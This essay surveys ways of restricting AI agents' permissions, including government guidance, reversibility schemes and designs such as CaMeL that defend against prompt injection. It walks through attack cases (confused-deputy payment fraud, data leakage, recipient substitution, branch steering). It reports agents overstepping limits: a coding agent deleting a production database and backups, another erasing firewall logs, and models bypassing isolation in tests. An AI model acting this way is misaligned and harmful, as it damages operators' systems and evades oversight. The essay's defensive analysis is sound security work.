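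LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, since both depend on honest probabilities. A firm that uses the predictor as a guardrail still faces a trade-off, because lowering the threshold for blocking a payment stops more fraud but also more legitimate payments.

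In another LawZero study, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models at one sentence in a text, and the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances, which switches off part of the network at random, during training. LawZero therefore raises the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. If so, good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

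LawZero's first product is likely to be more modest than the full design. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and that LawZero hopes to work with developers such as Cohere. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model for this early version. According to that plan, the guardrail would not be perfectly reliable, and a model trained to imitate people might have absorbed human-like goals.

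On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the Scientist AI at scale. The full system was therefore still in development. The safety argument for the Scientist AI does not cover a guardrail made from an ordinary language model.

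## The case for narrow permissions and low-risk tasks only

LawZero's predictor is still in development, but organisations have to decide now what to let ordinary agents do. In May 2026, six government cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and two from the US) issued joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies accept that agents are useful and that organisations already use them in critical infrastructure and defence. But they advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

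Narrow permissions and low-risk tasks each reduce risks that the other leaves. Even with least privilege, the invoice assistant has access to the payment service, and limiting it to low-risk tasks addresses permissions of that kind. If the assistant only sorts invoices into folders, the firm can tolerate the misuse of any permission it holds.

The agencies urge caution mainly because nobody can yet test agents well enough to vouch for them. Results can change with small differences in wording, tests only partly reflect real conditions, and a model may behave differently during evaluation. An organisation that can't establish how an agent will behave can still limit the damage the agent could do.

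### Only low-risk tasks, or low-risk tasks first

The agencies are inconsistent about how long agents should be limited to low-risk tasks. In their introduction, they tell organisations to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks, but in their conclusion they recommend deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with" such tasks, which implies that other tasks may follow. In one sentence of a summary page, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations both to deploy agents incrementally and to limit them to low-risk tasks.

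The rest of the document fits the milder reading. It recommends phased deployment with increasing access, separate domains for high-risk agents, and human approval for high-stakes actions. Organisations would need none of this if their agents never moved beyond low-risk work. The document also calls for controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier activities on its own. The most sensible interpretation is that organisations start with low-risk work and may go further once they have evidence.

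However, the agencies don't define a low-risk task. They recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leave the cut-off to each organisation, so two firms could follow the advice and reach opposite decisions about the same agent. They also say that containing risk should take priority over efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but they don't explain how to tell when that has happened.

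### How the restrictions work

The first restriction gives each agent a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A registry lists the known agents and their roles, and services refuse requests from any agent or key that isn't on it. If someone steals one agent's key, the firm can cancel it without locking out its staff or its other agents. The identity does little on its own, but the other checks depend on it to establish which agent sent a request.

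Those checks should happen at every call. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that receives its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them. An attacker takes over a scheduling component from an outside supplier, and the agent keeps using its old authorisation to call sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents handling billing and refunds. Under the recommended design, a central policy service would check each request when it arrives, so a withdrawn permission would not work for later requests.

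Credentials, the keys and passwords that give access to a service, should expire when the job ends, and the system should issue credentials for powerful actions only when they are needed. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a test version of the live system) on 24 April 2026 when it used a root API token, a key with very broad powers. A single command deleted the live database and its backups. If the agent had held only a temporary key to the test system, the command would have failed, whatever the agent had misunderstood.

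An allow list names the tools and versions that the organisation has checked, and the agent can call nothing else. This protects against malicious tools whose names resemble those of real ones, and against safe tools that change after approval. The agencies also want neutral, standardised tool descriptions, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

Isolation places agents in separate parts of the network, so an attacker who takes over one cannot easily reach another. It should also keep agents from writing to the logs that record their actions. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it". The agent can write to the whole file system, so it does both. If it could not write to the logs, the deletion would fail and investigators would still have the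 evidence.

Rollback means returning a misbehaving agent to an earlier version that worked properly. The agencies also want people to be able to audit and reverse an agent's work after a task. This is harder than rollback because the work may have affected other people.

Graduated autonomy means giving an agent few permissions at first and adding more only when evaluations support it. The organisation revokes permissions after failures, in some cases automatically, and the agent can never change its own permissions.

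The agencies don't say how much evidence justifies a wider permission, but simple statistics give a rough idea. If an agent processes 300 invoices without an error, the firm can be 95% confident only that the agent's error rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of processing 300 without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that future invoices resemble past ones, but an attacker can craft invoices that don't.

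### Redesigning a procurement agent

The agencies' fullest example is an agent that manages purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and makes the agent a "confused deputy", sending it carefully worded requests so that it uses its permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alarm, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

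The agencies' restrictions are enough to redesign this agent, though the agencies do not do so themselves. For example, the organisation could split the work between one agent that reads invoices and contracts and prepares payments, and another that can only carry out payments an employee has approved.

| Step in the failure | Restriction that stops it | Work the agent can no longer do alone |
|---|---|---|
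| A compromised tool joins the workflow | The allow list accepts only checked versions | Add or update a tool in the middle of a job |
| The tool gains the agent's full access | The tool has its own identity and can read only the current order | Let a tool search all the email, contracts and accounts |
| The agent changes a contract | The agent can read contracts but not edit them | Correct or renew a contract |
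| The agent approves a payment | The policy service issues a single-use credential after an employee approves the payee and amount | Approve payments |
| Other agents act on false information | Isolation, with a check at each handover | Start work in another department |
| The logs look normal | Logs outside the agent's control record who or what made each request | Correct its own records |

No single restriction is enough. If the attacker compromised the tool before the organisation checked it, the allow list will still let it through, and the later restrictions have to contain the damage. The single-use credential matters most, because the agent cannot move money without it.

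The redesigned system can still compare invoices with contracts, draft messages to suppliers and prepare each payment. It can't manage approvals by itself, which is what it was bought to do. Some risk also remains, because the compromised tool could change the account number on an invoice before the first agent reads it. The employee would have to notice the change, possibly after approving dozens of correct payments.

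### What US banks have restricted

Several large and mid-sized US banks have recently moved toward giving AI agents narrow permissions and only low-risk tasks. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), published on 23 November, links the change to cyber security tests that July, in which OpenAI models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. No bank has suffered such an incident, but several have set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

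Four people told Reuters that banks were separating their own agents from critical systems and reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a malfunctioning agent. Two described tighter limits on agents' credentials and on the systems they may use, and a firmer separation between test environments and daily operations. The remaining details each came from one person: banks were limiting how long an agent can run and how much work it can do, and keeping passwords and records out of its reach.

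A limit on running time gives an agent that has gone wrong fewer steps to do damage, and makes a long break-in harder to finish. It also interrupts long jobs that are going well. Kill switches have a drawback too, because a bank can't easily turn off an agent it depends on. One source said banks were therefore testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

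In those examples, the banks have adopted only half of the Five Eyes position. They are narrowing permissions, but fraud detection is hardly a low-risk, non-sensitive task, and Reuters reports that all major US banks use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management. The article doesn't name the banks or its main sources, and it gives no figures on whether the new limits have prevented harm or slowed work.

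Some banks already used narrow permissions. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported in 2025 that BNY had one agent that found weaknesses in the bank's systems, wrote code to fix them and asked a manager to approve the fix, and another that validated payment instructions. Neither had broad access to company information. Financial firms are stricter with outsiders' agents. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that major lenders are blocking customers' agents from making transactions, while brokerages such as Charles Schwab lean towards letting these agents read account data but not move money.

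### Reversibility as the test of autonomy

An organisation that wants to give an agent more autonomy needs a way to decide which actions to allow first. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that the choice should be based on whether an action can be reversed. This is attractive because a firm often can't predict whether an agent will make a mistake, but can find out in advance whether it could reverse one. An undo also works whether the cause was an honest error, an overeager action or a prompt injection.

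Suppose an agent gets one action in a hundred wrong. If it files 1,000 invoices and each misfiled one takes a minute to move, correcting its errors takes about ten minutes. If it makes 1,000 payments averaging £2,000 and sends ten to the wrong accounts, the firm has about £20,000 to recover. The agent is equally reliable at both jobs, but only the filing is suitable for it to do unattended.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) applies the test to an agent for security teams. The agent can isolate an email or cut off a live session by itself, but needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. For each action it proposes, it must also write a script that lets an analyst reverse the action with one click.

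*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a more detailed scheme with five classes. The last column gives examples for the invoice assistant.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act alone | Read an invoice |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Move an invoice to another folder |
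| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Place an order the firm can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Pay the wrong supplier |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act alone | Email confidential contracts to a stranger |

An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state was recorded in full, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the first two conditions because the agent deleted the backups along with the database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production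 database in 9 seconds* reports that the hosting company, Railway, later said it had recovered the data. PocketOS could not have counted on another company's help when it decided what the agent was allowed to do.

Software can make some actions reversible by saving a copy first. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before an agent overwrites a file, deletes one or changes a database. But it acknowledges that sent emails and requests to outside services may be irreversible, and recommends human approval for such actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise says that a developer can only partly reverse what an agent has done to the world, although they can always remove text from its context.

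Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added an edit by someone else, and then restored the original copy. This erased the other person's work in all eight cases. A procedure that merged the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. A useful undo therefore has to remove the agent's mistake and keep everything people have done since. Someone must also notice the mistake while the saved copy still exists.

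The test would let agents read a great deal but change little, because it would restrict them to tools with no outside effect or fully restorable effects. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 tool servers and found that about 62% had no outside effect. Of the 203 that did, 115 had irreversible effects and only 31 had fully restorable ones. These labels are uncertain, however. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were stricter.

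The classes did not reduce interruptions either. When the researchers replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, they found that the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times with the classes, compared with 1,895 times under a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. Any advantage of the classes must therefore come from asking about the right actions.

Reversible actions can still do harm before they are undone. *SENTINEL-RL* gives the example of quarantining a network's only active DNS server, which computers use to find one another by name. An analyst could reverse this with a click, but until then much of the network might stop working. The system therefore tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network first. Waghmare and Sufi likewise intend their classes to supplement judgements about severity and authorisation. *POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility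 by degree, taking into account each action's cost and side effects. The Five Eyes approach of weighing impact and likelihood alongside reversibility is harder to apply than a test of whether an action can be undone, but it would flag the DNS quarantine as risky.

### When nobody can list the permissions in advance

Least privilege depends on someone knowing in advance what a task requires. That is reasonable for sorting invoices, but not when a manager asks an agent to find out why supply costs have risen and do something about it. The agent might need old contracts, market prices or a supplier's email address, and nobody can tell which until it has started. If the manager grants everything it might need, the permissions are no longer narrow, but if she grants too little, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more access.

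The Five Eyes agencies partly concede this. They say agents differ from earlier language-model systems partly because they pursue underspecified goals, yet they recommend agents for repetitive, well-defined tasks. An ordinary program can often do such tasks, and the agencies themselves suggest considering other solutions or dropping processes of little value. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* understandably treats this as a warning that agents may not be worth the risk. Organisations that followed the advice strictly would not use agents for the work where they have the clearest advantage.

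One reply is to grant permissions as the task develops. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding each risky tool until the agent needs it and has authorisation to use it. Their software keeps a record, s, of the facts established so far. Each tool i has a set of facts it needs in order to work, Rᵢ, and a set that authorises its use, αᵢ. The agent can see a risky tool only if the tool lies on the chosen route to the goal and

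Rᵢ ⊆ s and αᵢ ⊆ s

which means that both sets of facts are already in the record. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the tools for sending and deleting never appear. If the user asks for a reply, the sending tool appears once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. A stranger's email cannot supply that confirmation, because text from outside is never allowed to count as authorisation.

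The tests used simulated email, calendar and file tasks, and a simple program that obeyed any planted instruction for which it could see the right tool. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible, but none did with the method in place, and the program still finished every task. Seven commercial and open language models gave similar results. They made the tool call the attacker wanted in 25% of trials when the software showed only the tools needed for the next step but ignored risk, and in none when it also required authorisation. However, when the software was tuned to put too little weight on risk, it planned routes that relied on tools it would then refuse to show, and half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed.

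The score is perfect by design, because an agent can't call a tool that isn't there. Writing the rules is harder. The researchers gave each of 100 tools a list of requirements, effects and risks, and two people labelling the tools disagreed about cases as simple as creating a draft. The researchers also gave each task a precisely defined goal, which an investigation into rising costs doesn't have. The method therefore improves the timing of permissions, but people still need to know what those permissions should be. It also doesn't stop an agent from misusing an authorised tool, for example by paying the right supplier the wrong amount. Limits on how data may flow through an agent address some of these cases.

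### Safe permissions that combine

Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that reads private files and visits web pages can leak a file's contents by including them in the address of a page it requests, even though it may seem unable to send anything. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any call that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They could identify the harmful action in 29 recorded attacks, and this rule would have stopped all of them to ask for approval. The simpler reading-and-writing rule would have stopped 18, and the whole difference came from treating web visits as a possible leak.

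The problem becomes harder with several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing each agent's permissions separately misses what agents can do through one another. In one of his examples, a requesting agent cannot release a restricted item, and a deciding agent can approve the release but has no use for the item. Both sets of permissions look sensible, but the requesting agent also writes the evidence for the decision, so anyone who takes over that agent can obtain the release by falsifying the evidence.

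Parisel proposes a standard he calls least autonomy, which has three conditions. No agent may reach too much of the organisation, whether directly or through other agents. Someone must have explicitly authorised every route by which one agent can influence another. And no such route may connect an agent that grants access with the agent that benefits, or join areas the organisation wants to keep apart.

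To apply these conditions, he measures the distance between two resources as

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. In his invented company, Finance and Engineering meet one level below the top. With F at 1.75, a resource in one is 1.75 × 2⁻³, or about 0.22, from a resource in the other. Two resources in different parts of Finance are only about 0.05 apart. If one agent writes to a file or queue that another reads, the method looks for the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. It records an influence only if that distance reaches a threshold the organisation has chosen.

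Parisel sets the threshold in his example at the distance between Finance and Engineering. At that setting, the method would miss the payment fraud in the procurement example if both agents worked only within Finance, because no two resources there can be more than about 0.06 apart. He leaves such local links to ordinary least privilege, the safeguard whose gaps he set out to fill. A lower threshold would catch the fraud but also flag many harmless pairs, because the method counts every possible influence, even those the agents never use. He has not tested the method in a real organisation.

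The redesigned procurement system has this weakness, because the second agent pays according to what the first one prepared. The Five Eyes agencies recommend strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another. The paying agent could take each supplier's bank details from a register that the first agent can't edit, and refuse any payment that doesn't match. An employee would have to keep the register up to date and confirm every change of bank details with the supplier.

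## The case for limits built into the system's design

The supplier register protects the firm even if someone completely fools the agent that reads the invoices. Many security researchers want to build whole agents on this principle. They share David C's view that designers should assume the model can be confused, and they design the surrounding software so that a fooled model still can't do serious harm. Their main concern is prompt injection, so most of their proposals do little about honest mistakes or users with bad intentions.

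In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain this view using the trusted computing base, a computer security term for the part of a system that an attacker can't influence and that its other protections depend on. In an ordinary computer, it consists of hardware and an operating system that apply a rule the same way every time. In many agents, it includes the language model, which may refuse a forbidden request 99 times and grant it the hundredth time. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that nobody can build provable defences on such a component, and they want conventional software to enforce the important limits.

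### Three properties to keep apart

The simplest version of this approach is a rule about which abilities an agent may combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to collect the data and send it to the attacker, but removing any one of them prevents this theft.

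An email assistant easily acquires all three. The mailbox holds private data, anyone who knows the address can put text in it, and the assistant can send replies. Removing its ability to send email may not be enough, since data can also leak through a web visit, an image the assistant loads or a link it shows the user. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Their makers mostly fixed the leaks by blocking the route the data took out. These fixes don't help users who connect tools from different suppliers, because no single supplier controls the combination.

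Willison's rule is about stolen data. It doesn't cover an instruction to delete the mailbox, which needs no way out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such cases by widening two of the properties. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of the following within one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
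- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or another reliable check. These are the choices for an email assistant:

| Properties | What the assistant can do by itself | What it can't do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read and summarise all the mail, and draft replies | Send a message to anyone outside a trusted list |
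| B and C | Search the old mail and send messages to anyone | Read new mail from unknown senders |
| A and C | Read and answer mail in a test environment | Open the user's real mailbox |
| A, B and C | Nothing consequential | Act without supervision |

Most people would choose the first row, since an assistant that ignores unknown senders misses new customers, and one confined to a test mailbox is no help. But even with the trusted list, a fooled assistant could still write to a colleague and ask them to approve something dangerous, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The third row also depends on a judgement about what counts as sensitive. An agent that can't see private data but can post on the firm's public website could do a lot of damage if nobody had classed the website as sensitive.

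Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a job. It might research suppliers on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the firm's files. Even if it had picked up an instruction on the web to leak the data, it would have no way to send it.

The invoice assistant has all three properties, so under the Rule of Two it could prepare the payments, but someone would have to approve them. Meta concedes that requiring approval fits badly with agents that work in the background, and that a person may approve a request without reading it.

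### One model plans and another reads

Both rules treat the agent as a single unit, so one stranger's email affects everything it is allowed to do afterwards. Dividing the agent keeps the email away from the part that makes decisions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a placeholder, such as "email summary 1". It can use this placeholder to tell the software to display the summary without receiving the text itself.

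The design's weakness is in its placeholders. Suppose the privileged model asks for Bob's email address and sends a document to whatever address comes back. An attacker who can edit the text that the quarantined model reads can supply their own address instead. The privileged model then carries out its plan unchanged, but the document goes to the attacker.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes this flaw and proposes a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with examples such as a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting, using the meeting notes to find his address and the document's name.

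The privileged model first turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. It does this from the user's words alone, before anything has opened the notes. In simplified form, the program might read:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
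document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software with no language model, then runs the program line by line. On the second and third lines, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks for one piece of information. The program can specify the form of the answer, so a request for an address can return only an address.

The interpreter also attaches labels, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its labels. The address came from the notes, so if an outsider could have written in them, the address counts as untrusted too.

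Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels on the tool's inputs against a set of policies. A policy might always allow reading the notes but allow sending an email only to someone the user already trusts. If Bob is in the user's contacts, the email goes out without an interruption; otherwise, the software asks the user first.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. The result depends on what they wrote.

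| Planted text | What happens |
|---|---|
| An order to send the attacker every file | Nothing, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the order has no tools |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The interpreter finds an untrusted recipient and asks the user before sending |
| The name of a different document | The interpreter fetches the wrong document, and sends it if the policy allows Bob to read it |

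The second attack would have worked against a system with two models but no labels. The third can work even against CaMeL, but the attacker gains little from it unless they are Bob.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection that CaMeL offers. The first is control-flow integrity. The privileged model writes the program and fixes which tools it can call, in what order and under what conditions. Outside text cannot add a step, however persuasive it is, because the privileged model never reads it.

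The second protection concerns data. Outside text can still determine the values used in each step, such as an address or an amount, and influence which planned branches the program takes. The labels restrict this only as far as the policies require. The full guarantee is that no tool will run on data that the policies forbid it to use, provided the interpreter works, the labels are accurate and the policies express what the user wants.

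The guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from making the contents of a permitted message false. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, a calendar entry invented by the attacker goes with it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a bad program that the model writes by mistake, or a correct program written for a dishonest user. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI, was nervous about asking ordinary users to do this.

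Some requests defeat the division between planning and reading. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies switched off, the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. This in effect recreated an ordinary agent inside the program, and the attack succeeded. CaMeL blocked the attack when the policies were switched on.

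*The LLMbda Calculus* also compares the few attacks that succeed against four independently built systems of this type, and finds much the same cases in each. In one, an assistant makes a payment by following directions in a document, which CaMeL's designers regard as outside the threats it addresses. In another, an assistant quotes hotel reviews word for word and the benchmark counts the quotation as a successful attack. The first case is close to the invoice assistant's daily work. CaMeL could stop that assistant from paying an account missing from the supplier register, but it can't tell whether the firm owes the sum on a registered supplier's invoice.

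Requiring an assistant to write its whole program in advance may have the unintended benefit of preventing overeager actions. For example, the assistant can't find the director's login halfway through and decide to use it. Letting it write a new plan after each obstacle removes this protection.

### What the other patterns give up

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. They doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely. All six designs follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The losses in the table come partly from the researchers' case studies and partly from the logic of each design.

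| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | Usefulness it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developers didn't foresee, and any step that depends on a result |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside text | Tasks in which one result decides what to do next |
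| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that require reading several documents together |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only through placeholders | Tasks whose instructions are in the outside text |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Steps nobody could anticipate, although branches and loops recover some flexibility |
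| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the details of the request |

Map-reduce suits part of the invoice assistant's job. To collect the month's invoices, the software gives each file to a separate model, which can output only whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then counted as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by sending a fake one. Context minimisation protects against the user's own text, for example when a customer tries to manipulate a sales chatbot to get a large discount.

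A fixed plan protects less than it seems to when its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has committed to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

For an email and calendar assistant, they expect these designs to reduce usefulness only slightly, because the choice and order of steps should rarely depend on a message's content. Telling regular collaborators about a holiday requires a plan that can handle a list of unknown length, but a program can do that. The remaining danger is in the text of the replies. When the user asks for a reply containing whatever information the sender wants, hidden instructions in the sender's email could make the assistant look up something confidential and encode it in characters that don't show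 on the screen. Neither a fixed plan nor a second model prevents this, and even a careful user who checks the draft could miss it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers mostly test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates settings such as banking and travel, and stores the state of each application as structured data. Agents act through a fixed set of tools with defined inputs, such as an email tool that takes a recipient, a subject and a body. Researchers measure how many ordinary tasks an agent completes, then plant attackers' instructions in the data it reads.

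The CaMeL paper, in a passage that Willison quotes, claims that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Researchers with competing systems have reported that CaMeL's security greatly reduces its usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on 97 harmless tasks and 629 attacks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the harmless tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. *AgentSys* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, also found no successful attacks against CaMeL. CaMeL completed about 30% of harmless tasks, less than half the share the model completed without a defence. These figures may be too low, because competitors have little reason to tune someone else's software, but the two groups got almost the same result.

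*SPA* (2026) reports results with and without label checks for a system that writes a plan before it acts. Turning the checks on reduced successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none, but it also reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. With the checks on, about 53% of runs stopped at a failed check, typically because the plan passed untrusted information to a more sensitive tool. Many ordinary tasks require this. For example, an assistant paying an invoice has to use the amount that a stranger wrote on it.

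Stopping four attacks lowered task success by 24 percentage points, but the benchmark may make this trade-off look worse than it is. In the tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL without its policies let through 138 of 141 attacks in one category when it ran on the model MiMo-v2.5. The value of the labels therefore depends heavily on which attacks the researchers try. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation because the newest models already resist that benchmark's standard attacks without any defence, and because its tasks are too short to show whether an agent can recover after a check blocks a step.

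Rules about data flow need not make an agent less useful. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested a set of them on five models. On AgentDojo, the rules raised average task success by 12.7% and reduced attack success by 23.7%, although they blocked some safe actions by Kimi K2.5, which was already nearly perfect. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark that puts the information an agent needs in the same document as the attack, task success rose by 6.5% and attack success fell by 40.9%. The drop in successful attacks probably explains part of the gain in task success, because an agent diverted by an attacker often fails its user's task too.

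### Agents that work through a screen

The strongest objection to these designs is that they need tools with clear meanings, which many agents lack. Computer-use agents look at screenshots and respond with clicks and keystrokes, so they can operate almost any program without special preparation. But a policy can restrict a tool called "send email" far more easily than a click at a certain point on the screen, which might open a menu, delete a file or approve a payment. The screen also mixes the application's own buttons with whatever strangers have written. The agent has to keep looking at it to decide what to do next, which CaMeL's design forbids its planner to do.

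Some researchers reply that developers should put the limits where actions have a clear meaning. Whatever an agent clicks in a browser, the browser ends up sending a request to the website. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that checks these requests using information from the website's developers. This suits browsers better than desktop programs, which have no single channel to monitor. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* goes further and proposes that agents use tools provided by websites instead of the screen. If every website offered a complete and trustworthy set of these tools, a program written in advance could handle every task in WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on realistic websites. Current websites don't, so this is mainly an argument about what to build.

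Foerster and colleagues kept the screen and adapted CaMeL to it. Their planner writes a long program with branches for what might appear on the screen. At each stage, the program uses a quarantined model to describe the screen, checks whether an expected condition holds, and follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program was fallbacks that never ran.

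They report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, when a task counts as complete if any of five attempts succeeds. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. This is closer to what a user would experience, because with five attempts someone would have to recognise which one had succeeded.

The security is weaker too. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. An attacker still can't add a step, but someone who controls part of a web page, such as an advert, can mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen and so choose which branch the program takes. To prevent this "branch steering", the researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw, but attacks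 got past both defences.

A more recent design plans one action at a time and hides the dangerous parts of the screen. In Secure-CUA, by Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, software covers everything outsiders wrote with labelled blanks. The planning model sees the covered screen and writes a small program for the next action only. If the program needs hidden information, it must state in advance what it will ask for and how it will use the answer. They express the requirement as

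a = f(T, g(U))

where a is the action, T is the trusted part of the screen and U is the untrusted part. The function g determines what information may come out of the untrusted part, and f determines what it may affect. The system fixes both before it reads U. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. Here g returns the review as plain text and f types it into that field. If the review says to paste it into the title field instead, those words simply end up in the description. Another model then finds the field using the covered screen, so a misleading advert can't redirect the click.

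Choudhary and colleagues ran the system on 400 WebArena tasks, with three models and five repetitions. It completed 53.55% of them, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the adapted CaMeL. The average loss was small, but results varied widely between models. With the protection, one model did up to 20.4 percentage points better on a website, while another did up to 13.4 points worse. The protected agent also took about three times as long as the unprotected agent.

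This result largely answers the claim that isolation makes a screen-based agent useless, but it doesn't yet show that the agent is safe in practice. The researchers ran these tasks without attacks and relied on a mathematical argument for security, which assumes that the software has correctly labelled all content from outsiders. They wrote the labelling rules by hand for four websites, and an agent that browses the wider web would need such rules for every site it visits.

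Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tried to automate the labels. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with the whole screen covered and uncovers only what its rules identify as belonging to the application. A mistake therefore usually makes the agent less useful, because it can't read a button, rather than exposing it to an attacker. In a test on 160 screens, the system covered all of the outsiders' free text, but also 62% to 77% of the trusted items, depending on which model wrote the rules.

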